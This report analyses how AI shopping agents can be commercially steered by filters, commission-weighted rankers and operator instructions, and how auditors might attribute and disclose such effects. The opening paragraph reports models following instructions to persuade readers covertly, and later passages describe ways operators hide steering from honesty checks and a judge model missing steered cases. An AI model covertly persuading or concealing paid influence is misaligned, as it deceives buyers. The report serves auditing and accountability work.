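Models don't always behave as these documents prescribe. In one condition, Salvi and colleagues instructed models to influence readers covertly, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly from the other models. Hiding the persuasion seems to create the kind of false impression the rules are meant to prevent. The other experiments don't test the rule against denial, because no customer in Wu and colleagues' study asked about sponsorship.

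Even perfect compliance would not affect the other two forms. If asked about favored brands, the model with the seal criterion would answer, "No, but I only recommend pairs with the SureFlight seal," and the model behind the altered query would answer, "No." Both would be following the honesty rules, because each would be reporting what it had read. An operator can steer buyers without making its model lie by rewriting an open instruction as a criterion or moving it to another component. Stricter honesty rules for models make doing so more attractive.

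### When the assistant belongs to the shop

An obvious objection is that shoppers expect a shop's own assistant to favor the shop, just as nobody expects neutral advice on running shoes from a Nike store. On this view, an instruction to prefer the house brand deceives no one, and the assistant has no more duty to announce it than a salesperson does.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) distinguishes shopping assistants by whom they represent. An assistant on a seller's site represents the seller. If a platform offers an agent to help the user shop, and the system prompt limits the options to favor a seller even when a lower price is available, the agent is not working entirely for the user. The instruction may be identical in both cases, and the difference is what the buyer believes about the agent.

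*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a related difficulty for models, which developers have mostly trained and tested on the assumption that the person in the conversation is the person to serve. An agent that represents someone else must stay loyal to that party while it talks to another. A shop's assistant does this with every customer, and a buyer's agent does it when negotiating with a shop. The same model may do both jobs, with only the system prompt to indicate which side it represents.

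Shoppers in an electronics store expect the staff to sell what the store stocks, but that expectation doesn't tell them which of six brands on the shelf has paid the store to promote it. A shopper who knows that an assistant favors the house brand can allow for it, for example by checking a competitor's price. If the shopper knows only that the assistant probably favors some product, they can't tell whether a recommendation reflects that bias or an honest assessment.

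Booking sites and general marketplaces fall between the two cases. They look like places to compare options, but they earn commissions on what they sell. View from the Wing notes that hotel booking sites steer customers and that airline reservation systems historically did too. In its view, Google Flights did not become corrupted, even though Google depends on advertising. A traveler can't reliably tell from the way an assistant talks which kind of site it belongs to.

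Buyers' expectation that a store's assistant will favor its own goods weakens further when a general assistant does the shopping. A buyer who opens a store's website can see whose site it is. But if the buyer's own assistant searches a saved catalog limited to that store, or relays a reply from the store's assistant, the buyer may not see the store's name until checkout. The buyer would then read a selection that favors the store as advice from their own assistant.

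## Testing which stage changed the choice

The model's stated reasons can cover only what is in its context, so to test the other stages, a tester has to change them and see whether the purchase changes. In stage replacement, the tester keeps the request and the language model the same, swaps one whole stage for a neutral version, runs the system many times with each version and compares the choices. The tester doesn't need to understand the ranker's code, but does need a way to run the system with a different ranker.

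Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language models at reading a log and naming the step at fault are right about 14% of the time on a benchmark of failed agent runs. Using one would take less work than testing each stage, but it would also need a log that shows the ranker's commission weight, and an operator that buys its search from a catalog provider won't have that log.

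Shah's software records a run, changes one step and has the agent redo every later decision. The tester can sample the same decision again, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the text the model has read or swap the model. For shopping, replacing the tool result is probably the most useful change, because the model receives the output of the filter and the ranker in that result.

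### The effect as a difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei define the effect of a commercial intervention as the chance of a product with the intervention minus the chance without it:

effect = P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

*x* is the product, *u* is the buyer's preferences, and *c* is the situation, such as the request and the conversation so far. π is the intervention, for example a commission weight in the ranker, and ∅ means no intervention. The second probability describes the choice the system would have made without the commercial steering, which is the neutral baseline.

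The "do" means that the tester changes the stage directly instead of comparing systems that already differ. A shop that ranks by commission may also have a smaller catalog and a cheaper model than one that doesn't, so comparing the two shops wouldn't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of those other differences.

A positive effect isn't necessarily bad for the buyer. If the maker of headphones A paid for promotion, the buyer might get the best pair more often. Measuring harm therefore requires a second number for what the buyer lost, which in the headphone example is fit.

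### A filter and a ranker that hide each other

Suppose the six-headphone system now has two steered stages. The ranker uses a commission weight of 3, and a saved filter excludes the seller of A, which refused to pay the operator a listing fee. The shortlist has three places, and the model still picks the best fit it sees. A tester who can replace both stages has four versions to run:

| Filter | Ranker | Shortlist | Purchase | Fit |
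|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | A, B, C | A | 90 |
| Steered | Neutral | B, C, D | B | 86 |
| Neutral | Steered | E, F, D | D | 80 |
| Steered | Steered | E, F, D | D | 80 |

The buyer's purchase comes from the last row, where steering lowers fit by 10 points. If the tester starts there and removes only the filter, the shortlist and the purchase stay the same. If the tester removes only the ranker's commission weight, the purchase changes from D to B, a gain of 6 points. Removing one stage at a time would attribute 6 points to the ranker and none to the filter, leaving 4 points unexplained. An operator that relied on this test would fix the ranker, keep the filter and go on selling B to buyers for whom A is the better fit.

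The filter looks harmless because A has to get past both stages. A's chance of reaching the shortlist is its chance of passing the filter times the chance that the ranker then keeps it. In the steered system both chances are 0, so replacing either stage alone still leaves A with no chance. Qiu and Mei describe whole agents as a longer chain, in which the agent calls a tool, the tool returns options, and the model picks a product. They call this a cascade because one early stage can determine everything after it.

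Starting from the neutral system doesn't solve the problem either. Adding only the filter causes a loss of 4 points and adding only the ranker's weight causes a loss of 10, so the separate losses add up to 14 points when the total loss is 10.

### Averaging over both orders

The Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this problem. The tester starts with the neutral system, switches on the steering one stage at a time, and records the cost each stage adds. The tester then repeats this in every other possible order and averages the added costs for each stage.

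The tester can switch on the steering in the two stages in either order. Switching on the filter's steering first lowers the score by 4 points (90 to 86), and adding the ranker's lowers it by another 6 (86 to 80). Switching on the ranker's steering first lowers the score by 10 points, and adding the filter's then changes nothing. The filter's average effect is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 points and the ranker's is (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, which add up to the whole loss. In both cases, the filter still runs before the ranker.

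*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the rule to divide credit among cooperating models, lists four conditions that no other rule meets together. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes any outcome gets nothing, and the shares for two combined problems equal the sum of the shares for each. The filter can't get zero under the third condition because it changes the purchase in one of the two orders.

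The split also depends on what the tester measures. The same four runs give three different answers:

| Question | Filter's share | Ranker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Which stage cost the buyer 10 points of fit? | 2 | 8 |
| Which stage raised the chance of D from 0 to 1? | 0 | 1 |
| Which stage lowered the chance of A from 1 to 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ranker alone is responsible for the sale of D, because D wins whenever the commission weight is on and never when it is off. But the filter and the ranker are equally responsible for A losing the sale, because either one would have been enough to cause it. The seller of A has as much reason to complain about the filter as about the ranker, although the filter did the buyer less harm.

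Shah checked the averaging on a simulated run with a known answer, in which a failure happened only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step. The values summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. Testing each step on its own gave effects that added up to more than the total.

This kind of overlap also appears in realistic shops. Li and colleagues could turn each of their eight steering techniques on or off separately. Used one at a time, the techniques lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases by amounts that add up to 105 percentage points, but with all eight on, the rate fell by only 48.3 points. They conclude that the techniques largely exploit the same weaknesses.

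They ran ten of the 256 possible combinations of switches, which is too few to calculate exact Shapley shares. At their 60 runs per combination, the full set would have taken 15,360 runs. Running every combination is feasible for a handful of stages, since three stages have 8 combinations and five have 32. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated all 32 for five optional components of an agent and found 183 cases that broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, so picking components one by one is unreliable. For longer runs, Shah's software samples random orderings up to a fixed budget.

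### How the system passes an audit of its model

Much of the testing so far covers only the model step. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials on seven models and expressed the effect of each badge or endorsement as an amount of money. This is a good way to compare models because it shows how much a cue matters.

The headphone system would pass a thorough audit of this type. An auditor could give the model all 20 possible shortlists of three pairs, and the model would pick the best pair every time. In use, though, the system always gives the model D, E and F, the only shortlist whose best pair has a fit as low as 80. The audit would be right about the model, but the buyer would still lose 10 points on every purchase.

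*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports a small experiment in which this happened. One model played two roles in separate calls. The questioner asked a simulated buyer one question, and the recommender read the answer and chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. Only the questioner's instructions changed. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases when those instructions were neutral, and also when they included a mild note that the platform benefited from one product. It chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases when the questioner was ordered to ask about that product's strong point and leave out its rival's. That question made the buyer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

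A different recommending model then received the same 120 saved questions and answers and made the same choice every time, so the choice changed with the questions but not with the model. A judge model checked whether the final recommendation fit the visible evidence and passed all 20 steered cases it was given, including five in which the buyer did clearly worse than with the best option. Another check, on whether the question had covered the real trade-off, flagged all 20. The buyers and their preferences were invented and every category used the same template, so the numbers are weak evidence about real shops, but the pattern is the one expected from the headphone arithmetic.

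### What an operator, an auditor and a buyer can each replace

The operator is in the best position, after the catalog provider, to test which stage changed the choice. It can save the system prompt, query, tool result and model's answer for each purchase, then rerun the model on the same text or with the operator's own filter or instructions removed. It has to replace the checkout with a dummy so that the reruns don't place real orders.

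An agent's operator usually can't change a ranker that belongs to someone else, but it may be able to switch off the paid part of the ranking. Going by Shopify's documentation, an operator in its promotion program could save two catalogs that differ only in the commission setting and send the same search to both. Shopify's limits on storing results would make it harder to replay old purchases.

Replays can also test single items. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results, keeps everything before that point identical and lets the agent continue. In the headphones example, deleting D from the shortlist would lead the model to buy E, showing that its choice depended on D. The test would not reveal A, because A never reached the shortlist and so can't be deleted from it.

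An outside auditor with a test account sees requests and answers, and can change only the stages that the product lets users change. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) changed one such stage, web search. They collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three AI engines, half with search on and half with it off, and measured how strongly the engines favored popular brands. With search off, a brand that Italians looked up on Google ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100. With search on, it appeared in 0.89 more, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance.

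The one-at-a-time test doesn't rule out web search as a cause of the favoritism. The model already knows the popular brands and the web pages mention them too, so the model's memory may produce the same result when the pages are removed. The travel data suggest this, because GPT-5.5 had already written the name into its first search for 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular. Turning off search also changed less than it might seem, because Gemini searched the web in only 44% of the calls where it could. These results don't concern payment, but another stage could mask the effect of a commission weight in the same way.

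In a sandbox, a simulated shop like the one Li and colleagues built, the auditor controls every setting. The auditor can learn how a model behaves in a shop that steers choices, but not whether any particular shop does so.

Asking several agents can change every stage at once, so if their answers differ, the buyer can't tell whether a ranker, a catalog or the model made the difference. Agreement may only mean that the agents search the same catalog. Asking several is still useful because one may mention a product that another left out. If another agent mentions A, the buyer can ask the first one to compare A with D by name.

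### The September 2026 audit of ChatGPT and Google

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested AI shopping advice from the outside. The researchers took 117 real questions that people had asked chatbots about physical products and submitted each one three times to five systems: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the two companies' developer APIs, and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. All requests went through the Netherlands, and the researchers used the two chatbot websites without logging in.

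| | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend in the first person ("my pick") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that call a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Products shared by two answers to the same question | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Websites shared by two answers to the same question | 26% | 30% | 46% |

The first two rows include only answers that recommended a product. The last two show the number of items two answers shared, divided by the number of distinct items in either answer. The product figures are probably somewhat low, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" were counted as different products.

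ChatGPT's recommendations differed from its own earlier answers about as much as from those in AI Overviews. It also presented its choice as a personal pick more often than any other system. A shopper who read one answer would have had no sign that asking again might bring up mostly different products.

The researchers also sent each question to the matching API a fraction of a second after the website answered. On average, the website and the API had only 12.0% of their source domains in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, far less than two answers from the same website did. So auditors who test the API, as most researchers do, are not testing what shoppers see.

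Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell which component caused that gap. The logged-out ChatGPT website doesn't show which model is answering, and they couldn't verify the one it named when asked. Model settings, search and other components might have differed between the website and the API. ChatGPT's API lists the pages its search returned, about 37 per question, of which the answer cited about three. But Gemini's API lists only the sources connected to the answer, so nobody outside Google can compare what its search found with what its model used. The audit didn't measure payment, and it doesn't show that any of these systems steers.

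This may change in Europe, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. The designation brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data. But auditors can't tell which stage caused a difference from data about past answers alone. They would need OpenAI to run the same question with one component swapped.

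### No agreed neutral ranking

Stage replacement needs a neutral version of the stage, and people may not agree on what that is. Setting the commission weight to zero leaves the relevance score, which may favor sellers with many reviews. An operator could argue that its partners ship faster or accept returns more readily, and that its filter is a proxy for quality. Qiu and Mei list the neutral baseline among the field's open problems, partly because commercial framing and a model's ordinary biases both work through emphasis and omission.

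Monaco and colleagues measured one of those ordinary biases by giving four models five product pages to rank and changing only the names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones, although nobody had paid for anything. A system without any commercial steering would still have this preference, so the product it chooses might not be the best one.

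A tester can check whether payment changed the choice by removing only the payment term and leaving the rest of the ranker alone. This works even if people disagree about what a perfect ranking looks like.

When even that is in dispute, the tester can try several baselines. The steered headphone system loses 10 points compared with a ranking by fit. It loses 7.25 compared with a shortlist of three pairs drawn at random, which would give the buyer an average fit of 87.25. No shortlist of three would lead this model to choose a pair worse than D, so people could dispute the size of the loss but couldn't claim that the steering helped the buyer. In real cases, a system will sometimes do better than one baseline and worse than another, and the answer then depends on the baseline.

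Li and colleagues' simulated shops avoid the dispute because each task has a single best product and the default order is unrelated to which product that is. This works in a simulation, but most real buyers have preferences that no auditor has recorded.

Filters are harder to replace with a neutral version than rankers are, because removing every filter would also remove the buyer's own limit of $200 for headphones. A reasonable neutral version keeps the buyer's conditions and drops those the operator added. Replacing one of the operator's filters shows what the buyer loses because of it, but not why the operator added it.

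### Chance, personal profiles and systems that change

A model's choices vary from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If a product's share of purchases is around 50%, ten runs of each version leave a margin of error of about 44 percentage points on the difference between them. With a hundred runs of each, the margin is about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, a tester needs about 680 runs of each version. But filters and rankers often return the same list for the same query, in which case the tester can save the list and repeat only the model step.

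Runs on the same request resemble one another, so 60 runs on 20 requests contain less information than 60 runs on different requests. Li and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all runs of a task together when they estimated their margins. Testers also need many requests because the same ranking rule can favor the best product for one buyer and a poor one for the next.

Shah describes a subtler mistake, which is comparing reruns with the single logged purchase. Suppose a buyer got D, but the model picks D from that shortlist only two times in three. A tester replaces a stage that has no influence, reruns the system and gets D 67% of the time. If the logged purchase counts as 100% D, that stage seems to account for 33 percentage points. The right comparison is with fresh reruns of the unchanged system, which would also give D about 67% of the time.

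Personalization mainly complicates tests run from outside the system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes "sock puppets", synthetic accounts that researchers give a made-up history. It lists limited visibility and unrepresentative samples among the weaknesses of outside testing. When Monaco and colleagues put a short profile of a thrifty buyer before the question, the advantage of a brand with ten times the Google searches fell from 0.98 to 0.80 answers out of 100. One likely reason is that the profile changed the engines' search queries. In three of the four sectors, the engines put a price word into at least one search in 86% to 96% of calls with the profile, compared with 25% to 46% without it.

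The remedy is to run both versions of the stage for the same profile, then average over profiles. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues instead used logged-out sessions, which keep account data from affecting the results but miss any treatment specific to logged-in customers. An operator could also recognize a test account and treat it better than a customer's, and an auditor would struggle to rule this out without access to logs.

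Finally, the system may change during the test. Prices move, products sell out and companies update models without notice. Maier and colleagues suspected such an update when GPT-4o behaved differently from the original flight study. If all the neutral runs happen on Monday and all the steered runs on Friday, these changes could be mistaken for an effect of steering. It is better to alternate the versions and run each pair close together, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did with their websites and APIs.

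Replaying saved inputs keeps the catalog fixed, but the model's answers can still vary. Shah notes that models on shared servers can give different answers to identical text even at their least random setting, while a model on the tester's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, repeated its answers exactly. His software therefore reports how often a replay matches the original run. If an unchanged replay rarely reproduces the logged purchase, the tester has little basis for explaining that purchase, but can still measure a stage's average effect over many runs.

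## What an explanation of the whole system would have to say

Stage tests can establish why the system sold headphones D, but someone still has to explain the result to the buyer. A system explanation of that purchase needs six items, which several companies hold. To complete the example, suppose the catalog lists 40 pairs of headphones, D costs $150, and the catalog provider and the operator share the 6% commission.

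| Item | In the headphone purchase | Who holds the fact | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many products the search covered | 40 pairs in one catalog | Catalog provider | At most a count of matches |
| Rules that excluded products | Wireless, under $200 | Buyer, operator and catalog provider | The buyer's conditions, but not a saved filter |
| What ranked the rest | Fit plus 3 × commission | Catalog provider | The order of the list |
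| Who pays whom, and how much | D's seller pays 6% | Seller, catalog provider and operator | A payment label, if one survives |
| Operator instructions | None that favor a brand | Operator | Those addressed to this model |
| The model's own reason | D is the best fit of three | Model | All of it |

Only the last item comes from the model. An operator could put the other five in the context and ask the model to write the whole account, but the model would then be copying facts that other parties supplied, and it might drop some of them. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, models that had read about a sponsorship left it out of most replies. Ordinary software can print all of these facts every time.

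A good account would also include what the buyer would have got without the payment, which someone has to work out. The catalog provider can rerun its ranker with the commission weight at zero and get A, B and C. But it can't tell which of those the model would pick, because the model runs in the operator's software. The operator can run the model on the new list, but only if the catalog provider sends it. So the two companies have to cooperate, and each purchase needs one more ranking and at least one more model call.

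Even simpler facts can be hard to bring together. In *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* (2026), a post on Shopify's developer forum, a seller of motorcycle parts reports that orders from ChatGPT's shopping results stopped in July 2026. A month later, Shopify's catalog still ranked one of the store's tires fourth of 20. ChatGPT listed ten other merchants for that tire, although the store's price of $133.99 would have been the second lowest. Shopify's support staff told the seller that the products were reaching ChatGPT, but couldn't supply receipts for the transfer and suggested asking ChatGPT's support. OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI's support staff can't manage merchants' Shopify catalogs, and refers merchants to Shopify's guidance.

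The merchant also asked ChatGPT, which answered that the store wasn't in the inventory its shopping search uses. That was a reasonable inference from the search results, but the model couldn't determine the cause. This is one merchant's account, and the cause may have been a technical fault, since the merchant notes that OpenAI had changed its product data format a few days before the orders stopped. Either way, a buyer would have had nobody to ask why the cheaper tire was missing.

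### Two explanations of the same purchase

The model's reason alone is the sentence it gave in both runs of the example:

> Of the options I compared, this pair fits your request best.

The operator, with the catalog provider's help, could print this instead:

> We searched 40 headphones in one catalog. Your conditions, wireless and under $200, ruled out 34. The catalog ranked the other six by suitability and seller commission, then sent our assistant three. The assistant found D the best fit of those three. Without commissions, the catalog would have sent A, B and C, and the assistant would have picked A. D's seller pays a $9 commission on this sale, $3 to the catalog and $6 to us. We did not instruct the assistant to favor any brand.

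Both explanations are true. The longer one is about eighty words, and most of its value to the buyer is in the fourth sentence, which names a product to look at instead.

An operator can improve the model's wording without the catalog provider's cooperation. "Of the options I compared" is true, but it suggests that the model decided what to compare. "Of the three options I was given, D fits best" tells the buyer how short the list was and that it came from somewhere else. The part about the three options is true however the ranker works, provided the model counts correctly. The claim that D fits best could still be wrong, for example if D's place in the list swayed the model, so the safest wording is "I picked D from the three options I was given."

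The wording also suggests a follow-up request. In the steered run A ranks fourth, so a buyer who replies "show me the next three" gets A, C and B, and the model switches to A. The request wouldn't bring A back if a saved filter had removed it. The phrase, like the original sentence, is the same with and without steering.

### OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT shopping

OpenAI's public help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* is an existing, partial explanation of a whole system. It covers ChatGPT's product results in general rather than any particular purchase, and OpenAI has rewritten it several times since the shopping features launched in April 2025.

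When ChatGPT's shopping features launched, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search* reported that the results were not paid ads and that OpenAI took no commission on sales. PPC Land's *OpenAI introduces shopping to ChatGPT with 1 billion weekly searches* (2025) quotes OpenAI's help page of the time, which said that ChatGPT selected products "independently" but that the order of the merchants selling a product was "predominantly determined by these providers", meaning the outside companies that supplied the product data. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* reported that ChatGPT didn't re-rank those merchants by price, shipping or return policy. The help page's disclosure was useful because readers could learn from it that companies other than OpenAI mostly set the order, and that asking ChatGPT about it would be pointless.

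In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let buyers pay inside ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that OpenAI had been counting on commissions from it. According to a news story reposted in Value the Markets' *OpenAI's ChatGPT now lets users buy from Etsy, Shopify*, OpenAI listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors for ranking merchants that sell the same product, but also said that ChatGPT wouldn't favor Instant Checkout items in its product results. Both statements can be true, because ChatGPT could choose which headphones to recommend without regard to checkout and then put a store that pays OpenAI at the top of the list of sellers. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) notes that two months later, after deals with Walmart, Etsy and Target, OpenAI was still promising no favoritism in its recommendations.

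OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in March 2026 and turned to helping people find products. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that merchants could send ChatGPT their product feeds and promotions, and named Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers already doing so.

By then, the help page's assurance was broader than at the launch. In a 2026 copy of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT selects product results independently and that they are not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". On November 23, 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that OpenAI had replaced this sentence with "Product results are not ads; how products and merchants are selected is described below." The report included no explanation from OpenAI.

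The deleted sentence does not prove steering, because a company that planned to let partnerships affect its results would have to delete it, but so might a company that found it inaccurate. The sentence was already hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, where OpenAI wrote that Shopify's catalog helps products appear "more accurately and completely" in conversations. Shopify is a partner, and if its data makes a product more likely to appear, a partnership influences the results even if no money changes hands. OpenAI also reworded two other sentences, so that ChatGPT now selects products "for you to buy" and shows "available ways to purchase", which suggests that it may have revised the page for a new purchasing feature. The deletion still hurts buyers, because they can no longer hold OpenAI to the old promise.

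Of the six items, the current page covers ranking best. OpenAI lists the buyer's query, saved memories and custom instructions, along with price, reviews and ease of use. It adds that ChatGPT considers the model's response from before it saw any search results, so a brand the model knew from training may have an advantage. Merchants selling the same product are ranked by factors "like" availability, price, quality and whether they are the maker or primary seller. OpenAI doesn't say how much each factor counts, and the word "like" leaves room for others.

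On the page, OpenAI cites its safety standards and product policies as reasons for exclusions, and warns that not every available product will appear. It doesn't say how many products a search covers. On payment, OpenAI states only that the results are not ads and that ads are separate. The page doesn't mention affiliate commissions, fees for data feeds or shares of sales, which might not count as ads.

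The page also has no change history. Search Engine Roundtable learned of the November edit from a post on X and confirmed it by comparing the live page with an archived copy. Meanwhile, the arrangements behind the page had gone from no commissions to hoped-for commissions and partly back in under a year, so an explanation without dated versions would be of little use to someone asking about a purchase made last spring.

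### Records that could support an account

Any operator can write a short, reassuring explanation, so someone else has to be able to check it. Salvi and colleagues note that conversational shopping agents are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

The operator can keep a log of each purchase, with the request, the query, the saved filter in force, the search result as it arrived, the text the model read, its answer and what the app displayed. Such a log would settle questions about the operator's own code. For example, if a payment label is in the search result but not in the text the model read, it was lost between the two. The log would still be incomplete, because the operator never receives the products that fell off the list, and Shopify's ban on storing commission values prevents it from recording the commission on a promoted product. The operator could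 also edit the log before showing it to anyone.

A digital signature makes edits detectable. The catalog provider would use a secret key to compute a short code from each search result, and anyone could check that code with the matching public key. If the operator changed "commission 6%" to "commission 0%", the check would fail. The signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate or complete. A catalog provider could sign a list that shows no payments while collecting a flat monthly fee from the seller ranked first. Signed receipts would have helped the motorcycle store by showing whether Shopify's data for the tire ever reached OpenAI.

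A catalog provider can also commit itself to facts that it doesn't want to publish. It would combine the full ranking of the six headphones, including all the scores and the commission weight, with a random number that keeps anyone from guessing the contents by trial and error. It would then compute a fingerprint of the result, a short code that in practice no other text produces. The buyer would receive only the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the contents. In a dispute, an auditor could demand the full ranking and the random number and check that they yield the same fingerprint, so the provider couldn't substitute an altered ranking later. Other software routinely uses both techniques, but it is unclear whether any shopping catalog applies them to its rankings.

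An outside auditor then has to open the records. The auditor would draw purchases at random, rerun the ranker without the payment term and compare the results with the accounts that buyers received. If a share *q* of the accounts is false and the auditor recognizes a false one on sight, the chance of catching at least one in *n* purchases is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2% of accounts are false, an auditor who checks about 150 purchases has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If one in a thousand is false, the auditor has to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the auditor, not the company, picks the sample and that the payment is somewhere in the records. A flat fee might appear only in a contract or a bank statement, and an auditor who looked only at the software would miss it.

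### Trade secrets and sellers who learn the rules

A catalog provider may object that its ranking is a trade secret. But the sample account includes only the two ingredients of the ranking, not the scores or the weight. Its wording would be the same at any weight above 2.1, because D, E and F fill the shortlist at every such weight.

European law already draws roughly this line. Under the European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects businesses that sell through platforms, a marketplace has to describe the main parameters of its ranking and, if sellers can pay to influence the ranking, the effect of paying. It doesn't have to disclose its algorithms, but it can't withhold the main parameters for commercial reasons. McCann FitzGerald's *New Ranking Guidelines for Online Platforms and Search Engines*, a law firm's summary, describes the same balance in the guidelines to the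 regulation. These duties require a general description, not an account of a particular purchase. They also may not last, because the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the regulation's repeal among the changes in a pending package of digital laws.

Another proposal would require disclosure of payments for each purchase. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), presented on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26(4)(b) would cover any agent whose provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent would have to disclose the payment or conflict and get the buyer's confirmation. In the headphone purchase, the operator would have to disclose its $6. If the catalog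 provider kept the whole $9, the clause might not apply, at least as William Fry summarizes it, although the commission would have steered the purchase just as much.

Sellers who learn the rules may also exploit them. For example, a seller who knows exactly how much reviews count can better judge how many fake ones to buy. The Platform-to-Business Regulation therefore exempts from disclosure information that would, with reasonable certainty, let sellers deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This is a good reason to keep the details of quality signals private, but it hardly applies to payments. A seller who learns that commissions buy places can respond by paying a commission, which is the arrangement the catalog provider already offered.

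That response has a drawback. If A's seller reads the sample account, it learns that A lost the sale because it paid no commission. At a weight of 3, a commission of 3% would raise A's score from 90 to 99, above D's 98 and back onto the shortlist, and the model would pick A. The buyer would get the best pair, but A's seller would be paying for a place that A would have had for free in an unpaid ranking, and might raise its price to cover the commission. Disclosure to buyers could therefore lead more sellers to pay.

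### Too much information, and labels that change little

Few people want to read an eighty-word explanation before they buy a cable. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2021), the EU's ranking guidelines call for at least a second layer of explanation beneath a plain list of parameters. They also suggest simulators that show the expected effect of payment on a ranking, compared with a baseline. For the headphones, the top layer could be one line: "A commission changed this recommendation. Without it, the recommendation would have been headphones A." The eighty-word explanation would be one tap away, and the signed records would be available to auditors.

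An operator could show that line only when payment had changed the result, so most buyers would not have to read it. But leaving it out would then amount to claiming that payment had made no difference, and auditors would have to check purchases without the line as carefully as those with it.

A harder objection comes from Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, in which a warning and a "Sponsored" label barely reduced sponsored choices. If people who know about the sponsorship buy the book anyway, a longer account may be wasted effort. The labels did inform some readers, since detection accuracy about doubled, to 35.1%. They may also have affected choices, even though the difference was not statistically significant, because the standard errors allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1.

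The label also gave readers less information than an explanation of the whole system would. It marked a book as sponsored but did not show what the reader would have seen otherwise, and the model went on praising the book. The closest the study came to a fuller explanation was after the shopping task, when Salvi and colleagues told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In all three persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. Readers who had seen the labels throughout did so as often as the rest.

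Some of them may have resented the experiment, and the stakes were a dollar and a novel. A headphone buyer who learned that A fits better and costs about the same would have a stronger reason to switch than a reader choosing between two unfamiliar novels. An experiment could test this by naming the displaced product on the label for half of the buyers.

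## Who is responsible when the speaker is sincere

The longer account of the headphone purchase combined facts from the seller, the catalog provider and the operator. Because the facts were spread among them, it is hard to say who misled the buyer. The model reported what it had read, and the company that set the commission weight never spoke to the buyer. Travel agents and doctors have also given honest advice based on screens that someone else had biased, and US authorities had to decide whom to hold responsible.

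### Booking screens that favored their owners

From the mid-1970s, several US airlines supplied travel agencies with terminals that listed flights, fares and available seats and could print tickets. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985) that airlines owned five of the six systems, that 57% of airline ticket sales by value went through them, and that few agencies had more than one.

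An owner could move its own flights up the list by adding a time penalty to its competitors' flights. In the court's hypothetical, a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. With a 30-minute penalty, United's system sorts Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30, so United's comes first. The penalty works like the commission weight in the headphone ranker.

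The screen still showed the real departure times, so a "moderately alert" travel agent would not have been fooled about which flight was closer to noon. But each screen held only eight flights, and the penalties could push a more convenient one onto the next screen, which appeared only if the travel agent pressed a button. A travel agent who recommended the best flight on the first screen could be sincere, like the model that picks D from a shortlist without A.

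The court thought the advantage would seem small, but it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra revenue. After the first rules took effect, GAO, the audit office of Congress, still listed the exact amount among the unresolved questions in its report *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*.

Those rules came from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 1984 prohibited airlines from biasing their reservation systems, except against certain foreign airlines. It had no authority over the one system that no airline owned. The Board also stopped United from deleting connecting flights that two airlines sold under one airline's code. United had called these listings deceptive, but the Board kept the job of protecting passengers from deception for itself. An operator that says it filters out sellers to protect buyers raises the same doubt about whether that is its real motive.

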